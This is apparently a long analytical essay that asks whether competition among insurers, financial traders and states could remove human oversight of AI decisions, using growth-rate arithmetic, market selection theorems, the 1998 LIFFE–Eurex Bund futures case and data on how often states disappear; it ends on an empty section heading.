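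Announced rules test foresight more directly. Suppose a government says that insurers will be liable for unchecked decisions starting in two years. The rule doesn't affect profits until then, so a firm that looks only at current profits has no reason to change before it takes effect. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models such firms and shows that they can all end up automating even though they have no beliefs about the future.

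A slow response also does not prove that firms are short-sighted. In the model, firms can reorganise only at random moments, because rebuilding a team takes time. If the average wait is two years, only about 39 per cent of firms will have had a chance to reorganise within a year of the announcement, and 63 per cent within two. The analyst should therefore concentrate on insurers that had an opportunity to change, such as those whose contracts with an AI supplier came up for renewal before the rule took effect. If even these insurers kept dismissing examiners until the last month, they were probably responding to current profits or to each other, unless they knew that they could rehire quickly.

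## Estimate how fast replacement alone would remove human oversight

If no insurer changes its practice, human checks can disappear only as insurers without them take over the market. An analyst can work out how long this would take from the difference between the two groups' growth rates. If oversight is disappearing much faster than that, most of the change must come from insurers changing their own practice.

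### From a growth gap to a number of years

Let *g* be the growth gap, meaning the yearly growth rate of insurers without checks minus that of insurers with checks. As before, x is the market share of insurers without checks. The ratio x/(1 − x) grows at the rate g, so after t years it has multiplied by e^(gt). When insurers with checks fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the market, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. Setting e^(gt) equal to 81 gives

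t = ln(81)/g ≈ 4.4/g

| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years for firms with oversight to fall from 90 to 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 220 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 50 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 4.4 |

These are continuous growth rates. If one group grows by 2 per cent over a year and the other by 10 per cent, g is ln(1.10/1.02), or about 0.076, and the fall takes 58 years.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting and ending market shares. With a gap of 10 points, firms with oversight take 24 years to fall from 99 to 90 per cent of the market, and another 24 to fall from 10 to 1 per cent.

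### Fisher's theorem

The statistician Ronald Fisher stated in 1930 that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, shows that this follows from the Price equation if each group grows at a fixed rate. Let the trait z be w itself, a group's size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, and the second term is zero because no group's w changes, so average fitness changes by

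Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

For example, if half the market grows by 2 per cent and half by 10 per cent, the variance is 0.0016 and w̄ is 1.06. Average growth therefore rises from 6 per cent to 6.15 per cent the following year.

With two practices, the variance is x(1 − x) times the square of the growth gap, where x is the market share of one practice. When one practice has 99 per cent of the market, the variance is about a twenty-fifth of its value in an evenly split market, so selection slows as the population nears uniformity.

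Insurers may also grow at very different rates because of luck or location. If these factors help insurers with and without checks equally, the average level of checking stays the same.

Karev notes that this version of the theorem requires each group's fitness to stay constant, and that real populations often break this condition. The insurers' prisoner's dilemma breaks it too, since average profit fell from 10 to 7 as unchecked decisions spread. But the formula for t requires only that the gap between the two groups' fitness stay constant, and in that example the gap was always 2.

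### Estimating the growth gap

An analyst can start with the cost of oversight as a share of total costs. If examiners account for 3 per cent of Alder's costs, Birch can't gain more than a 3 per cent cost advantage by dismissing its own examiners, and it may lose some of that by paying bad claims. Faster settlement could also attract customers, so the analyst should estimate the value of speed separately.

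The next step is to estimate how much faster a lower price makes an insurer grow. Suppose insurers with checks have half the market, a fifth of all customers shop around each year, and 60 per cent of those shoppers choose an insurer without checks. Insurers with checks keep 40 per cent of the market and win another 8 per cent from the shoppers, ending the year with 48 per cent. That makes g about 8 points a year, at which rate their share would take 55 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent. Even if every shopper chose an insurer without checks, the fall would take about ten years, because four fifths of customers stay with their insurer each year.

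The growth gap from a price cut may also be temporary. If the customers who care about price all leave Alder within two years, the rest may stay indefinitely.

The rate of closures also limits how fast replacement can remove oversight. Suppose 8 per cent of insurers close each year, whether or not they have checks, and an insurer of the same size without checks replaces each one. The share of insurers with checks would take 26 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent. If all the closures were among insurers with checks, it would take ten years. Real closures would probably remove oversight more slowly, since many firms that close are small and some replacements will have human reviewers.

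Firms also close for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, followed American firms founded in 2004 for their first eight years. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in exits, and profitability had no significant effect. Market selection was stronger in services than in manufacturing, so selection among insurers may be stronger than the weak link between productivity and growth among manufacturers suggests.

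Historical figures from Esposito and Zhang allow a rough check. If every American firm that entered after 1978 had operated without human oversight and every older firm had kept it, oversight would still have covered 58 per cent of employment twenty years later. At the same proportional rate of decline, coverage would have taken about 85 years from 1978 to fall to 10 per cent.

### How much faster AI adopters grow

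Several studies have found that firms using AI grow faster. *From the firm- to the application-level*, a 2026 review of research on AI in organisations, lists one by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, who found that American firms investing in AI grew faster between 2010 and 2018. The growth came mainly from developing new products and was concentrated among larger firms. The review also lists a French study in which firms that adopted AI had higher sales and employment, although using AI for administrative processes had a slightly negative effect.

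An analyst could take a low estimate of g from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. If firms without AI gained nothing, the growth gap would be about 0.27 percentage points a year.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, provides a basis for a higher estimate. It uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, the study used adoption rates among similar American firms to isolate the effect of AI on European ones. It found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent. This is a one-time increase, but suppose that adopters gained another 4 per cent on their rivals every year and turned all of it into growth.

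| Estimate | Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 90 to 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low: executives' forecast for output | 0.27 | about 1,650 |
| High: a 4 per cent gain repeated every year | 3.9 | about 112 |

No market will stay the same for 1,650 years, so the low estimate means that replacement would be negligible. Both estimates also measure the effect of using AI, which Alder did too, whereas the analyst wants the effect of removing human oversight. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to more capital per worker and found no job losses, so dismissing reviewers probably contributed little to the gain. The growth gap from dropping oversight could be smaller than these figures or, where review is slow and expensive, much larger.

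Simply comparing adopters with other firms can also mislead, because the two groups already differed before adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies with more employees were more likely to adopt OpenAI's business product. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, companies that used AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee, perhaps because less productive companies outside the technology sector find AI more attractive.

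The formula can also be used to calculate g from an observed decline in oversight. If human oversight fell from 90 to 10 per cent of a market in three years through replacement alone, g must have been about 146 points a year, which means that firms without oversight more than quadrupled in size each year relative to firms with it. An analyst who finds no such growth can conclude that most of the change took place inside firms.

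### The Bund contract moves to Frankfurt

Growth gaps of this size occur. In 1998 the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) lost almost all its trading in Bund futures, which are contracts to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a set price on a later date. LIFFE's traders shouted their orders in a pit. At its Frankfurt rival, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which became part of Eurex, traders entered orders on screens and a computer matched them.

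The figures below for January 1997 and for July and October 1998 come from Pirrong (2005), *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, which examined trading records from both exchanges. The February figure comes from Paterson (1998), *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates*, and the March and April figures come from Verity (1998), *Liffe still losing ground to rival*. The May figure is calculated from trading volumes in Callaway (1998), *Futures traders silenced by German rival*.

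| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% |
| February 1998 | 39% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| May 1998 | 17% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

In 1997, LIFFE lost about 1.1 percentage points of market share a month, so g was roughly 55 points a year. At that rate, a fall from 90 to 10 per cent would take eight years. Between February and April 1998, g was about 600 points a year, and at that rate the same fall would take nine months. A forecast that assumed g would stay at its 1997 value would therefore have greatly overestimated how long the fall would take.

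The shift to Frankfurt accelerated because customers wanted to trade where other customers traded. A large order barely moves the price in a busy market, but each trader who leaves makes the market a little worse for those who stay. Pirrong estimated how many contracts it took to move the price by half the minimum price step. In June 1997 it took 537 in London and 97 in Frankfurt. By March 1998 it took 163 in London and about 424 in Frankfurt, and by June it took 35 in London and about 540 in Frankfurt.

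The DTB started the rush by capping its fees in January 1998, so that medium-sized and large traders paid almost nothing for an extra trade. Its market share rose by 17 percentage points that month. Pirrong concludes that a cost difference of around 3 per cent can be enough to tip a market of this kind.

The DTB needed size as well as lower fees to compete, and it had that size because the German banks that owned it had sent it their orders for years. From 1997 it also placed terminals in London and the United States. Hodson (1999), LIFFE's chief executive at the time, recalls in *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* that LIFFE's members could hardly resist the terminals. He says that these members, who owned LIFFE, had "no loyalty whatsoever" to it when profits were at stake.

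### Selection and choice in the Bund case

LIFFE's board had discussed electronic trading before the collapse. In July 1997 its elected members split 10–10 on whether to put most of the exchange's resources into it. Hodson and two outside directors voted in favour, making the vote 13–10, but he considered the decision weak because it lacked consensus.

LIFFE temporarily waived its fees in late 1997, as the DTB had done, but it did not respond to the January cut until late March, when it announced that it would reduce its charge from 42p to 25p a contract. That month it also announced plans for an electronic system that would run alongside the pits by the end of 1999. *Outcry over Germans' offer to Liffe members* (Patterson, 1998) reports that in April the DTB offered every LIFFE member a free six-month trial with a rent-free terminal. In June, 98 per cent of LIFFE's members voted to adopt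 electronic trading as soon as possible.

The pit lost the Bund contract through selection among exchanges. LIFFE kept trading the contract in a pit and the DTB kept trading it on screens, while the market moved from LIFFE to the DTB. Deliberate choices drove this selection, since customers picked the exchange that suited them and the DTB cut its fees to attract them.

LIFFE gave up its other pits by deliberate choice. It still dominated trading in short-term interest-rate contracts, where its volume had risen by 58 per cent that year, so customers had not yet forced it to change. LIFFE (1999) reported a pre-tax loss of £64 million for 1998 after setting aside £81 million for the move to screens. But the exchange survived. FIA's *Liffe story* (2024), a futures trade association's tribute, recounts that LIFFE built a successful electronic system, closed its last pits in November 2000 and joined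 the Euronext group in 2002 for £555 million.

Hodson wondered whether a firmer vote in July 1997 could have saved the Bund contract. He thought an electronic system might have been ready for testing by the second quarter of 1998, which would have been very late given the market shares above.

Pirrong expects such collapses to be rare. When Eurex tried to take trading in US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade a few years later, the Chicago exchange cut its fees before Eurex opened. Eurex had no group of loyal banks there and won only a trivial share in its first months. The Bund case is evidence about the speed of replacement but not about the loss of human oversight, because people still decided what to buy and sell on the DTB's screens.

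### Do short AI generations speed things up?

Hendrycks argues that selection could act on AI very quickly, because many generations of AI systems could pass within one human generation, perhaps even within minutes. The arithmetic supports this for AI systems. If one kind of AI system gains 5 per cent on another in each generation, the other takes about 90 generations to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the population. That is 90 years with yearly generations, seven and a half with monthly ones, and less than two with weekly ones.

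But short generations alone don't make selection fast. By Fisher's theorem, selection needs differences in fitness, so a million identical copies made in a minute produce no selection. And if developers test each version for a month before deciding which to build on, each round of their selection takes at least a month.

Short generations also help practices spread by copying. Each new release gives managers another chance to reconsider whether they need reviewers, and a supplier could turn off a review step for all its customers in a single update. In both cases, oversight would decline within existing firms.

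Rapid AI development speeds up selection among firms much less than it speeds up the replacement of AI systems. Alder could replace its AI system every month, but its customers would still leave only when their contracts came up for renewal. The speed of AI development alone therefore gives little support to Hendrycks's claim that firms that resist AI will be outcompeted.

Faster AI development could still speed up replacement by widening the growth gap, g. Suppose g starts at 2 points a year and rises by 2 points every year because unchecked AI keeps getting cheaper and better. Firms with oversight would then fall from 90 to 10 per cent in 20 years, instead of the 220 it would take if g stayed at 2 points. So an analyst should estimate g again after each major improvement in AI, and check whether firms that kept their reviewers benefited too.

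### What could widen the gap

Winner-take-all markets are the clearest danger, as LIFFE found. To identify them, an analyst can ask whether customers benefit from using the same firm as everyone else. They do with exchanges, online marketplaces and payment networks. They benefit much less in motor insurance, where Alder's policyholders lose little when their neighbours move to Birch, at least until Alder has too few customers left to cover its fixed costs.

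Replacement would also be faster if new firms were cheap to start. Buteau reports that *AI-Native Firms* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, found that venture-backed start-ups built around AI had 25 per cent fewer employees than others. If newcomers without human oversight took 5 per cent of a market each year from all existing firms in proportion to their size, firms with oversight would fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the market in about 43 years. At 20 per cent a year, this would take just under ten years. Needing fewer employees makes it easier to start a firm, but a new insurer still has to obtain a licence, raise capital and persuade people to switch.

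Investors can widen the gap before AI has saved anyone money. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied 30 years of AI innovation and found that a firm's market value rose by an average of $71 million after an AI patent, more than after any other kind of patent. Firms with AI patents also grew faster than firms with other innovations, though the effect on the whole economy was not yet visible. These firms were developing AI, not removing human oversight, but investors may reward both for the same reason. A firm with plenty of capital can price below cost for years, and a cautious rival with better claims decisions may run out of money first.

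## Check what survival rewards: evidence from financial markets

Economists' most precise studies of whether competition rewards good decisions are of financial markets, because a trader's success is measured in money and the rules of exchange are simple enough to model.

The *market selection hypothesis* is the claim that markets eliminate those who do not act like profit or wealth maximisers. Alchian and Friedman applied the idea to firms. In finance, it means traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money to traders with accurate ones, until prices reflect only the accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), who coined the phrase, note in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that economists relied on this argument for decades before anyone examined it formally.

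### A market in coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ann knows this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. Each starts with £100 and bets all their money every round, dividing it between heads and tails according to the probabilities they believe. In the first round, Ann puts £60 on heads and £40 on tails, and Ben puts £50 on each. They then share the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on the winning side. If the first toss is heads, Ann ends the round with £109.09 and Ben with £90.91. If it is tails, Ann has £88.89 and Ben has £111.11.

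However rich they are, heads multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows each round by an average of

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201

This number is the *relative entropy* of Ben's belief, a standard measure of how far a set of probabilities is from the true ones. Ben's share of the wealth falls from half to a tenth when the ratio reaches 9, which takes about ln(9)/0.0201 ≈ 109 rounds. Even then, Ben has roughly a one in eight chance of being ahead by luck.

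If a round is a trading day, 109 rounds take about five months, but they take more than a century if a round is a year, as it might be for an insurer whose customers renew annually.

The odds in this market imply a probability of heads equal to the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 55 per cent and approaches 60 per cent as Ann gets richer. Blume and Easley, whose model this example follows, show that this implied probability changes exactly like the estimate of a statistician who starts with equal confidence in Ann's and Ben's theories. But it won't settle at the true probability if no trader believes it. If Ann thought that heads came up 55 per cent of the time, she would still ruin Ben, and the implied probability would settle at 55 per cent.

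### Spending can outweigh accuracy

Suppose that Ann spends 5 per cent of her wealth each round and Ben spends 2 per cent. Ben's lower spending moves the logarithm of their wealth ratio in his favour by ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031 a round, which is more than the 0.020 that Ann gains from being right. Ann's share of the wealth therefore falls from a half to a tenth in about 200 rounds. To beat Ben, she would have to spend less than about 4 per cent.

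Ann is still the better forecaster and may also enjoy life more, but she loses because she saves less of her wealth.

### Theorems for and against the hypothesis

One of the first formal analyses, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991), cast doubt on the hypothesis. It modelled traders who misjudge how risky assets are. Those who underestimate the risk buy more risky assets and can earn higher average returns than accurate traders. They can, with a probability close to one, end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more. This result assumes that they do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that if these traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders could profit by betting against them.

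In 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and betting in a market where their own trades set the prices. The winning rule is the one that makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest on average. A trader who bets like Ann and saves at least as much as anyone else follows such a rule. Rational traders whose attitudes to risk differ from Ann's can lose to irrational ones, because the choices that make a person happiest may not make their share of wealth grow fastest.

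Alvaro Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save. He proved in 2000 that if some traders have accurate expectations and everyone is equally patient, only traders with accurate expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to economies with *complete markets*, in which people can bet on every event that might affect them. Attitudes to risk no longer matter there. Survival depends only on beliefs and on the discount factor β, which is the value a trader places on consumption next round as a fraction of its value this round. When the true probabilities and the traders' beliefs stay the same every round, each trader has a survival index of

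ln β − relative entropy of the trader's belief

and any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With the preferences that lead people to bet in proportion to belief, a trader spends the fraction 1 − β of wealth each round, so the index also covers Ann and Ben:

| | β | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |

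These proofs assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) dropped that assumption and studied traders who differ only in their beliefs. They found that the hypothesis still holds if there is a ceiling on relative risk aversion, meaning how strongly people dislike gambling a given fraction of what they consume. It can fail if neither resources nor relative risk aversion is limited. If risk aversion rises fast enough as people consume more, traders may end up with similar shares even as their disagreement grows, and the inaccurate ones survive.

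Survival also becomes harder to predict when traders learn. Blume and Easley show that, among traders who all eventually discover the truth, those who start with more unknowns to estimate learn more slowly and vanish. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares competing learning algorithms by their *regret*, which is how far an algorithm's growth falls short of that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An algorithm survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's, so one whose average regret shrinks to zero can still lose everything to a slightly faster learner. But in this model, if the fast learner's list of possible theories leaves out the true one, a slower algorithm that assumes less will drive it out, even if a theory on the list comes very close.

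The theorems so far apply to traders who live forever. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a model in which people die and newcomers replace them. The hypothesis fails in this model because people with accurate beliefs die before they have time to profit from them, while those who were right in the past hold the wealth and set the prices.

### How long elimination takes

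Inaccurate traders may take a very long time to vanish, even where the theorems predict that they will. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows. In the model, survival depends on an index that combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion. If investors differ only in accuracy, those with wrong beliefs eventually disappear, but Yan found the process "excessively slow" with realistic numbers. If their preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can take over the market.

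Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, examined an investor with accurate beliefs who feels losses on shares more keenly than gains. This investor avoids shares and so grows poorer relative to an investor without that aversion. But the decline is slow, and after 100 years the loss-averse investor still has on average more than half of its initial share of wealth. A two per cent difference in patience is enough to make the loss-averse investor dominate instead.

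Easley and Yang also found that the loss-averse investor stops affecting share prices long before running out of wealth, by not buying any shares. By contrast, in an example from *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003), an extreme pessimist has lost almost everything a quarter of the way through the period modelled, but share prices may still be about five times as volatile as they would be without the pessimist, who bets on disasters that are unlikely but would matter enormously. A trader's share of wealth is therefore a poor measure of influence. Size can be a poor measure in other markets too, since a small insurer that cuts its premiums may force much larger ones to respond.

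Most of this evidence comes from mathematical models. Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues tested the idea on real people in *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?* They followed 5,164 clients of a British brokerage who bet on the movements of share indices between 2006 and 2012. The least profitable clients tended to quit sooner than average, and so did ill-disciplined ones, who closed winning positions more readily than losing ones. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but the most profitable clients also tended to quit sooner than average, possibly to protect their gains. New clients became more ill-disciplined over the period, which worked against any improvement from bad traders leaving.

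An analyst who calculates a growth gap from closures should therefore count separately any firms whose owners left after doing well.

### Markets in which neither side wins

Some models predict that good and bad traders will coexist indefinitely. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) applies the replicator equation to disciplined traders and undisciplined ones, who follow emotion or rules of thumb. Disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of undisciplined traders, so they do best when they are rare. Undisciplined traders benefit when disciplined traders are common, because prices are then closer to their true values and trading is easier.

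In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than the alternative, and disciplined traders settle at 37.5 per cent of the market from any mixed starting point. If AI eliminated this extra cost, Zhang's formula gives them 62.5 per cent. They would take over completely only if discipline were at least 0.6 cheaper than the alternative. If each group mainly harms the other, the same 37.5 per cent becomes a tipping point, and only one kind of trader survives. Zhang suggests that this could happen if many traders relied on similar data and models.

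Blume and Easley are sceptical of financial models built on the replicator equation. They suspect that economists often choose it because it is familiar, without checking that it matches how traders learn. Still, the example suggests something to look for in an industry that is delegating to AI. If insurers without human examiners mishandle many claims, their disappointed customers may move to the few insurers that still have them. Human checks would then become more profitable as they became rarer, and a growth gap measured when most insurers had examiners would overstate the danger to the last few that keep them.

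### What this means for human oversight

Ben's victory has a hopeful counterpart, because a patient owner who reinvests can sustain a costly practice. Suppose Alder earns 8 per cent a year on its capital because it pays examiners, while Birch earns 10 per cent. Alder's founder takes out 1 per cent and reinvests the rest, and Birch's shareholders take out 4 per cent. If each firm's business grows in line with its capital, Alder grows by 7 per cent a year and Birch by 6 per cent, so Alder gains market share even though its examiners make it less profitable. Alder would need more than 230 years to reduce Birch from half of the market to a tenth, but it only has to avoid shrinking to sustain the practice.

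The same arithmetic can help a reckless firm. If Birch's investors are happy to wait for dividends, Birch may outgrow Alder even though it makes worse decisions and earns lower profits. An analyst who saw only the growth rates would conclude that dropping the checks had helped Birch. To avoid this mistake, the analyst should compare firms that pay out similar shares of their profits and can raise money on similar terms.

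Risk can mislead an analyst as well. Suppose that dropping the checks lets Birch grow by 5 per cent a year relative to Alder, but that each year there is a one in twenty chance of an undetected fault that costs it 70 per cent of its business. Birch's average relative growth is 1.25 per cent a year, which looks attractive. But gains and losses multiply over time, and the average logarithm of its growth is negative:

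0.95 ln(1.05) + 0.05 ln(0.30) ≈ −0.014

Birch will almost certainly shrink relative to Alder in the long run. But it has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without such a fault, in which case it will have grown 63 per cent more than Alder. Someone studying a single decade would probably conclude that recklessness leads to faster growth.

With many reckless insurers, the outcome depends on whether they fail together. De Long and colleagues argued that although any one noise trader will probably do badly, a lucky few grow so fast that the group prospers. Blume and Easley reply that this holds only with infinitely many traders, and that any finite group's share of wealth eventually falls almost to zero. They are right about the very long run, but a thousand insurers with Birch's odds and unrelated faults could together outgrow the cautious ones for more than a century, longer than any regulator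 plans for. If all thousand used the same AI system and it failed everywhere in the same year, the group would do no better than Birch alone.

### Where firms differ from traders

Ben never goes bankrupt, because he always has some money on the winning side. He keeps a small share of the pool and could recover after a run of tails. But an insurer has fixed costs and must hold reserves, so it would close long before its market share fell to a thousandth. Bankruptcy can also put firms that maximise profits at a disadvantage. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail within a finite time, because paying out spare cash leaves them less to cover losses in a bad year. Other firms have some chance of surviving for ever, and if newcomers are varied enough, nearly all the firms left after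 a long time will not have been maximising profits.

These models also leave out the advantages of scale. A trader with £1 million earns the same percentage return as one with £100 who makes the same bets. But many firms become cheaper or more useful to customers as they grow, as the exchanges competing for Bund futures did, so an early lead can matter more than the quality of firms' decisions.

Firms also lack complete markets. Alder may be certain that Birch's unchecked AI will go badly wrong, but it can't buy a contract that pays out when this happens. Blume and Easley give an example of how this can hurt the better forecaster. Two people save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes that it triples their money. The optimist saves more, and the accurate saver's wealth falls by a third each period relative to the optimist's.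 At that rate, the accurate saver's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to a tenth in less than six periods. If the two could bet on the return, the accurate saver could win the optimist's money. Without such a market, investors who overestimate what AI will earn can keep putting money into firms that delegate, and those firms will grow even though the forecasts are wrong.

Traders also pay for their own errors, whereas policyholders may bear the cost of an insurer's errors. When they do, selection among insurers does not tend to favour accurate decisions, even over a very long period.

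Finally, these models mostly leave out imitation. Blume and Easley defend this for well-developed financial markets, where people trade much faster than they learn from each other. They accept that the reverse may hold in small, slow markets, such as housing in Ithaca, New York. Motor insurance, with its yearly policies, is closer to Ithaca housing than to a stock exchange. Alder's managers will therefore probably have copied Birch, or decided not to, well before enough customers have switched insurers for selection to determine the outcome.

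## Apply the test to states, armies and public administrations

States also compete, but their citizens can't switch to a rival every year the way policyholders can. A state that falls behind may instead lose a war, some territory or its influence. A state's tax offices and welfare agencies rarely have a competitor. So the cause of AI delegation may differ between a state, its armed forces, its battlefield tactics and its public agencies.

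### Waltz's two mechanisms

*Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, gives the best-known account of competition between states. No world government protects states, so each has to protect itself, and Waltz compared them to firms that must survive in a market. He described two ways this pressure makes states alike. Under selection, states that protect themselves badly grow weaker, and rivals destroy some of them. Under *socialization*, states survive but change by copying successful rivals and adopting shared norms.

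Waltz's example of copying was Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who persuaded Germany to build a battleship fleet, arguing that the country could challenge Britain at sea only with similar ships and doctrine. He illustrated shared norms with the Bolsheviks, who despised conventional diplomacy when they took power but were practising it by 1922. Lecture notes on the book from MIT OpenCourseWare add that states come to resemble each other more in conduct than in culture or type of government.

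John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and relied on selection instead of assuming that governments calculate well. States often ignore the balance of power, and those that do tend to suffer for it. This is close to Alchian's argument about firms, with defeat in place of bankruptcy.

But Waltz expected few states to disappear. He asked readers which would still exist in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or companies such as Ford, IBM and Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. The Soviet Union lasted only twelve more years, though no rival conquered it.

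### Why technology seems to give the orders

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses this kind of competition to explain why technology often appears to dictate how people live, an idea he named "military–economic adaptationism" in 2015. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he notes that historians who study one invention closely find people arguing, making choices and reaching dead ends. Over centuries, however, the same kinds of technology keep spreading, including some that left many people worse off. Farming, for example, probably harmed the typical person's health for thousands of years.

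The interview's introduction summarises his explanation with the image of an open door, which Jedlička also used. Technology opens the door, and military and economic competition pushes people through it. Societies can refuse a powerful technology, but others may then conquer or sideline them.

Its main example is Japan, whose rulers had deliberately limited technological development for centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Tokyo Bay with American steam warships, and the United States then forced Japan to open to trade. Within 15 years, new rulers had taken power in the Meiji Restoration and begun a desperate effort to catch up. The old government fell under the pressure that Dafoe describes, but Japan survived, so among states this was socialization.

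In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that countries adopt new technology in general to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up adoption. A leader who adopts such policies is making a deliberate choice, since the attack may never come.

Other writers think competition leaves more room for choice than this. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects cases of premodern societies whose technology took surprisingly different paths, and concludes that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. It is less clear how far this applies to modern states, which can watch each other's weapons tests by satellite. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing.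 It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by assuming that an army that won with an AI system needed that system to win.

### How often states disappear

Whether selection can drive delegation among states depends on how often states fail. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has studied this, counting a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state.

Nearly half of the states on an 1816 map no longer exist, according to the publisher's description of Fazal's 2007 book *State Death*. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal writes that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

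These figures allow a rough estimate of how fast selection could work. One state died every three years, out of around 65 (about a third of today's number), so roughly 0.5 per cent of states died each year. Suppose that every state that died had required human approval for the use of its weapons, and that a new state without this rule replaced it. The share of states with the rule would take 160 years to fall from 90 to 10 per cent. If states with and without the rule were equally likely to die, the fall would take more than 400 years. Both estimates use the death rate from the violent period, so selection would be slower in a more peaceful one.

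Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although neither changed any borders. She attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the Second World War.

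Fazal also found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more, and buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Poland, for example, disappeared in 1795 after Prussia, Russia and Austria divided it among themselves. In Price equation terms, the covariance between military strength and survival was small, so even frequent deaths would have done little to spread efficient armies.

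The norm also protects states with poor armies. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who showed that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from worrying about invasion. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army. On this evidence, a state that kept people in charge of its weapons could survive for a long time even if that put its army at a disadvantage.

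Researchers disagree about which states to count. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *States and their international relations since 1816*, list 482 states from 1816 to 2016, including many that commonly used datasets omit. Some were short-lived, such as Dagestan, which lasted from 1834 to 1859 according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. Datasets that omit such states may understate how dangerous the nineteenth century was, particularly outside Europe.

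In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Douglas Lemke examines the period after 1945 and finds that Fazal's result does not hold if the data cover only the developing world. There, state death became rarer only among "territorial contenders". The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch explains that these include unrecognised governments that control territory, such as Somaliland's, and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. A norm between recognised states should not have protected them, so something else may have made conquest rarer.

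States can also lose territory without dying. According to Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026), Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* reports that large conquests have become less common since 1945 but small, targeted seizures have continued. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) writes that the norm against conquest is now crumbling and that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the most serious recent violation. If the norm collapses, she expects states that border great powers to face the greatest danger. An analyst should therefore not rely on the post-1945 rate to estimate the risk to Moldova or Taiwan.

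### Armies that copy the winner

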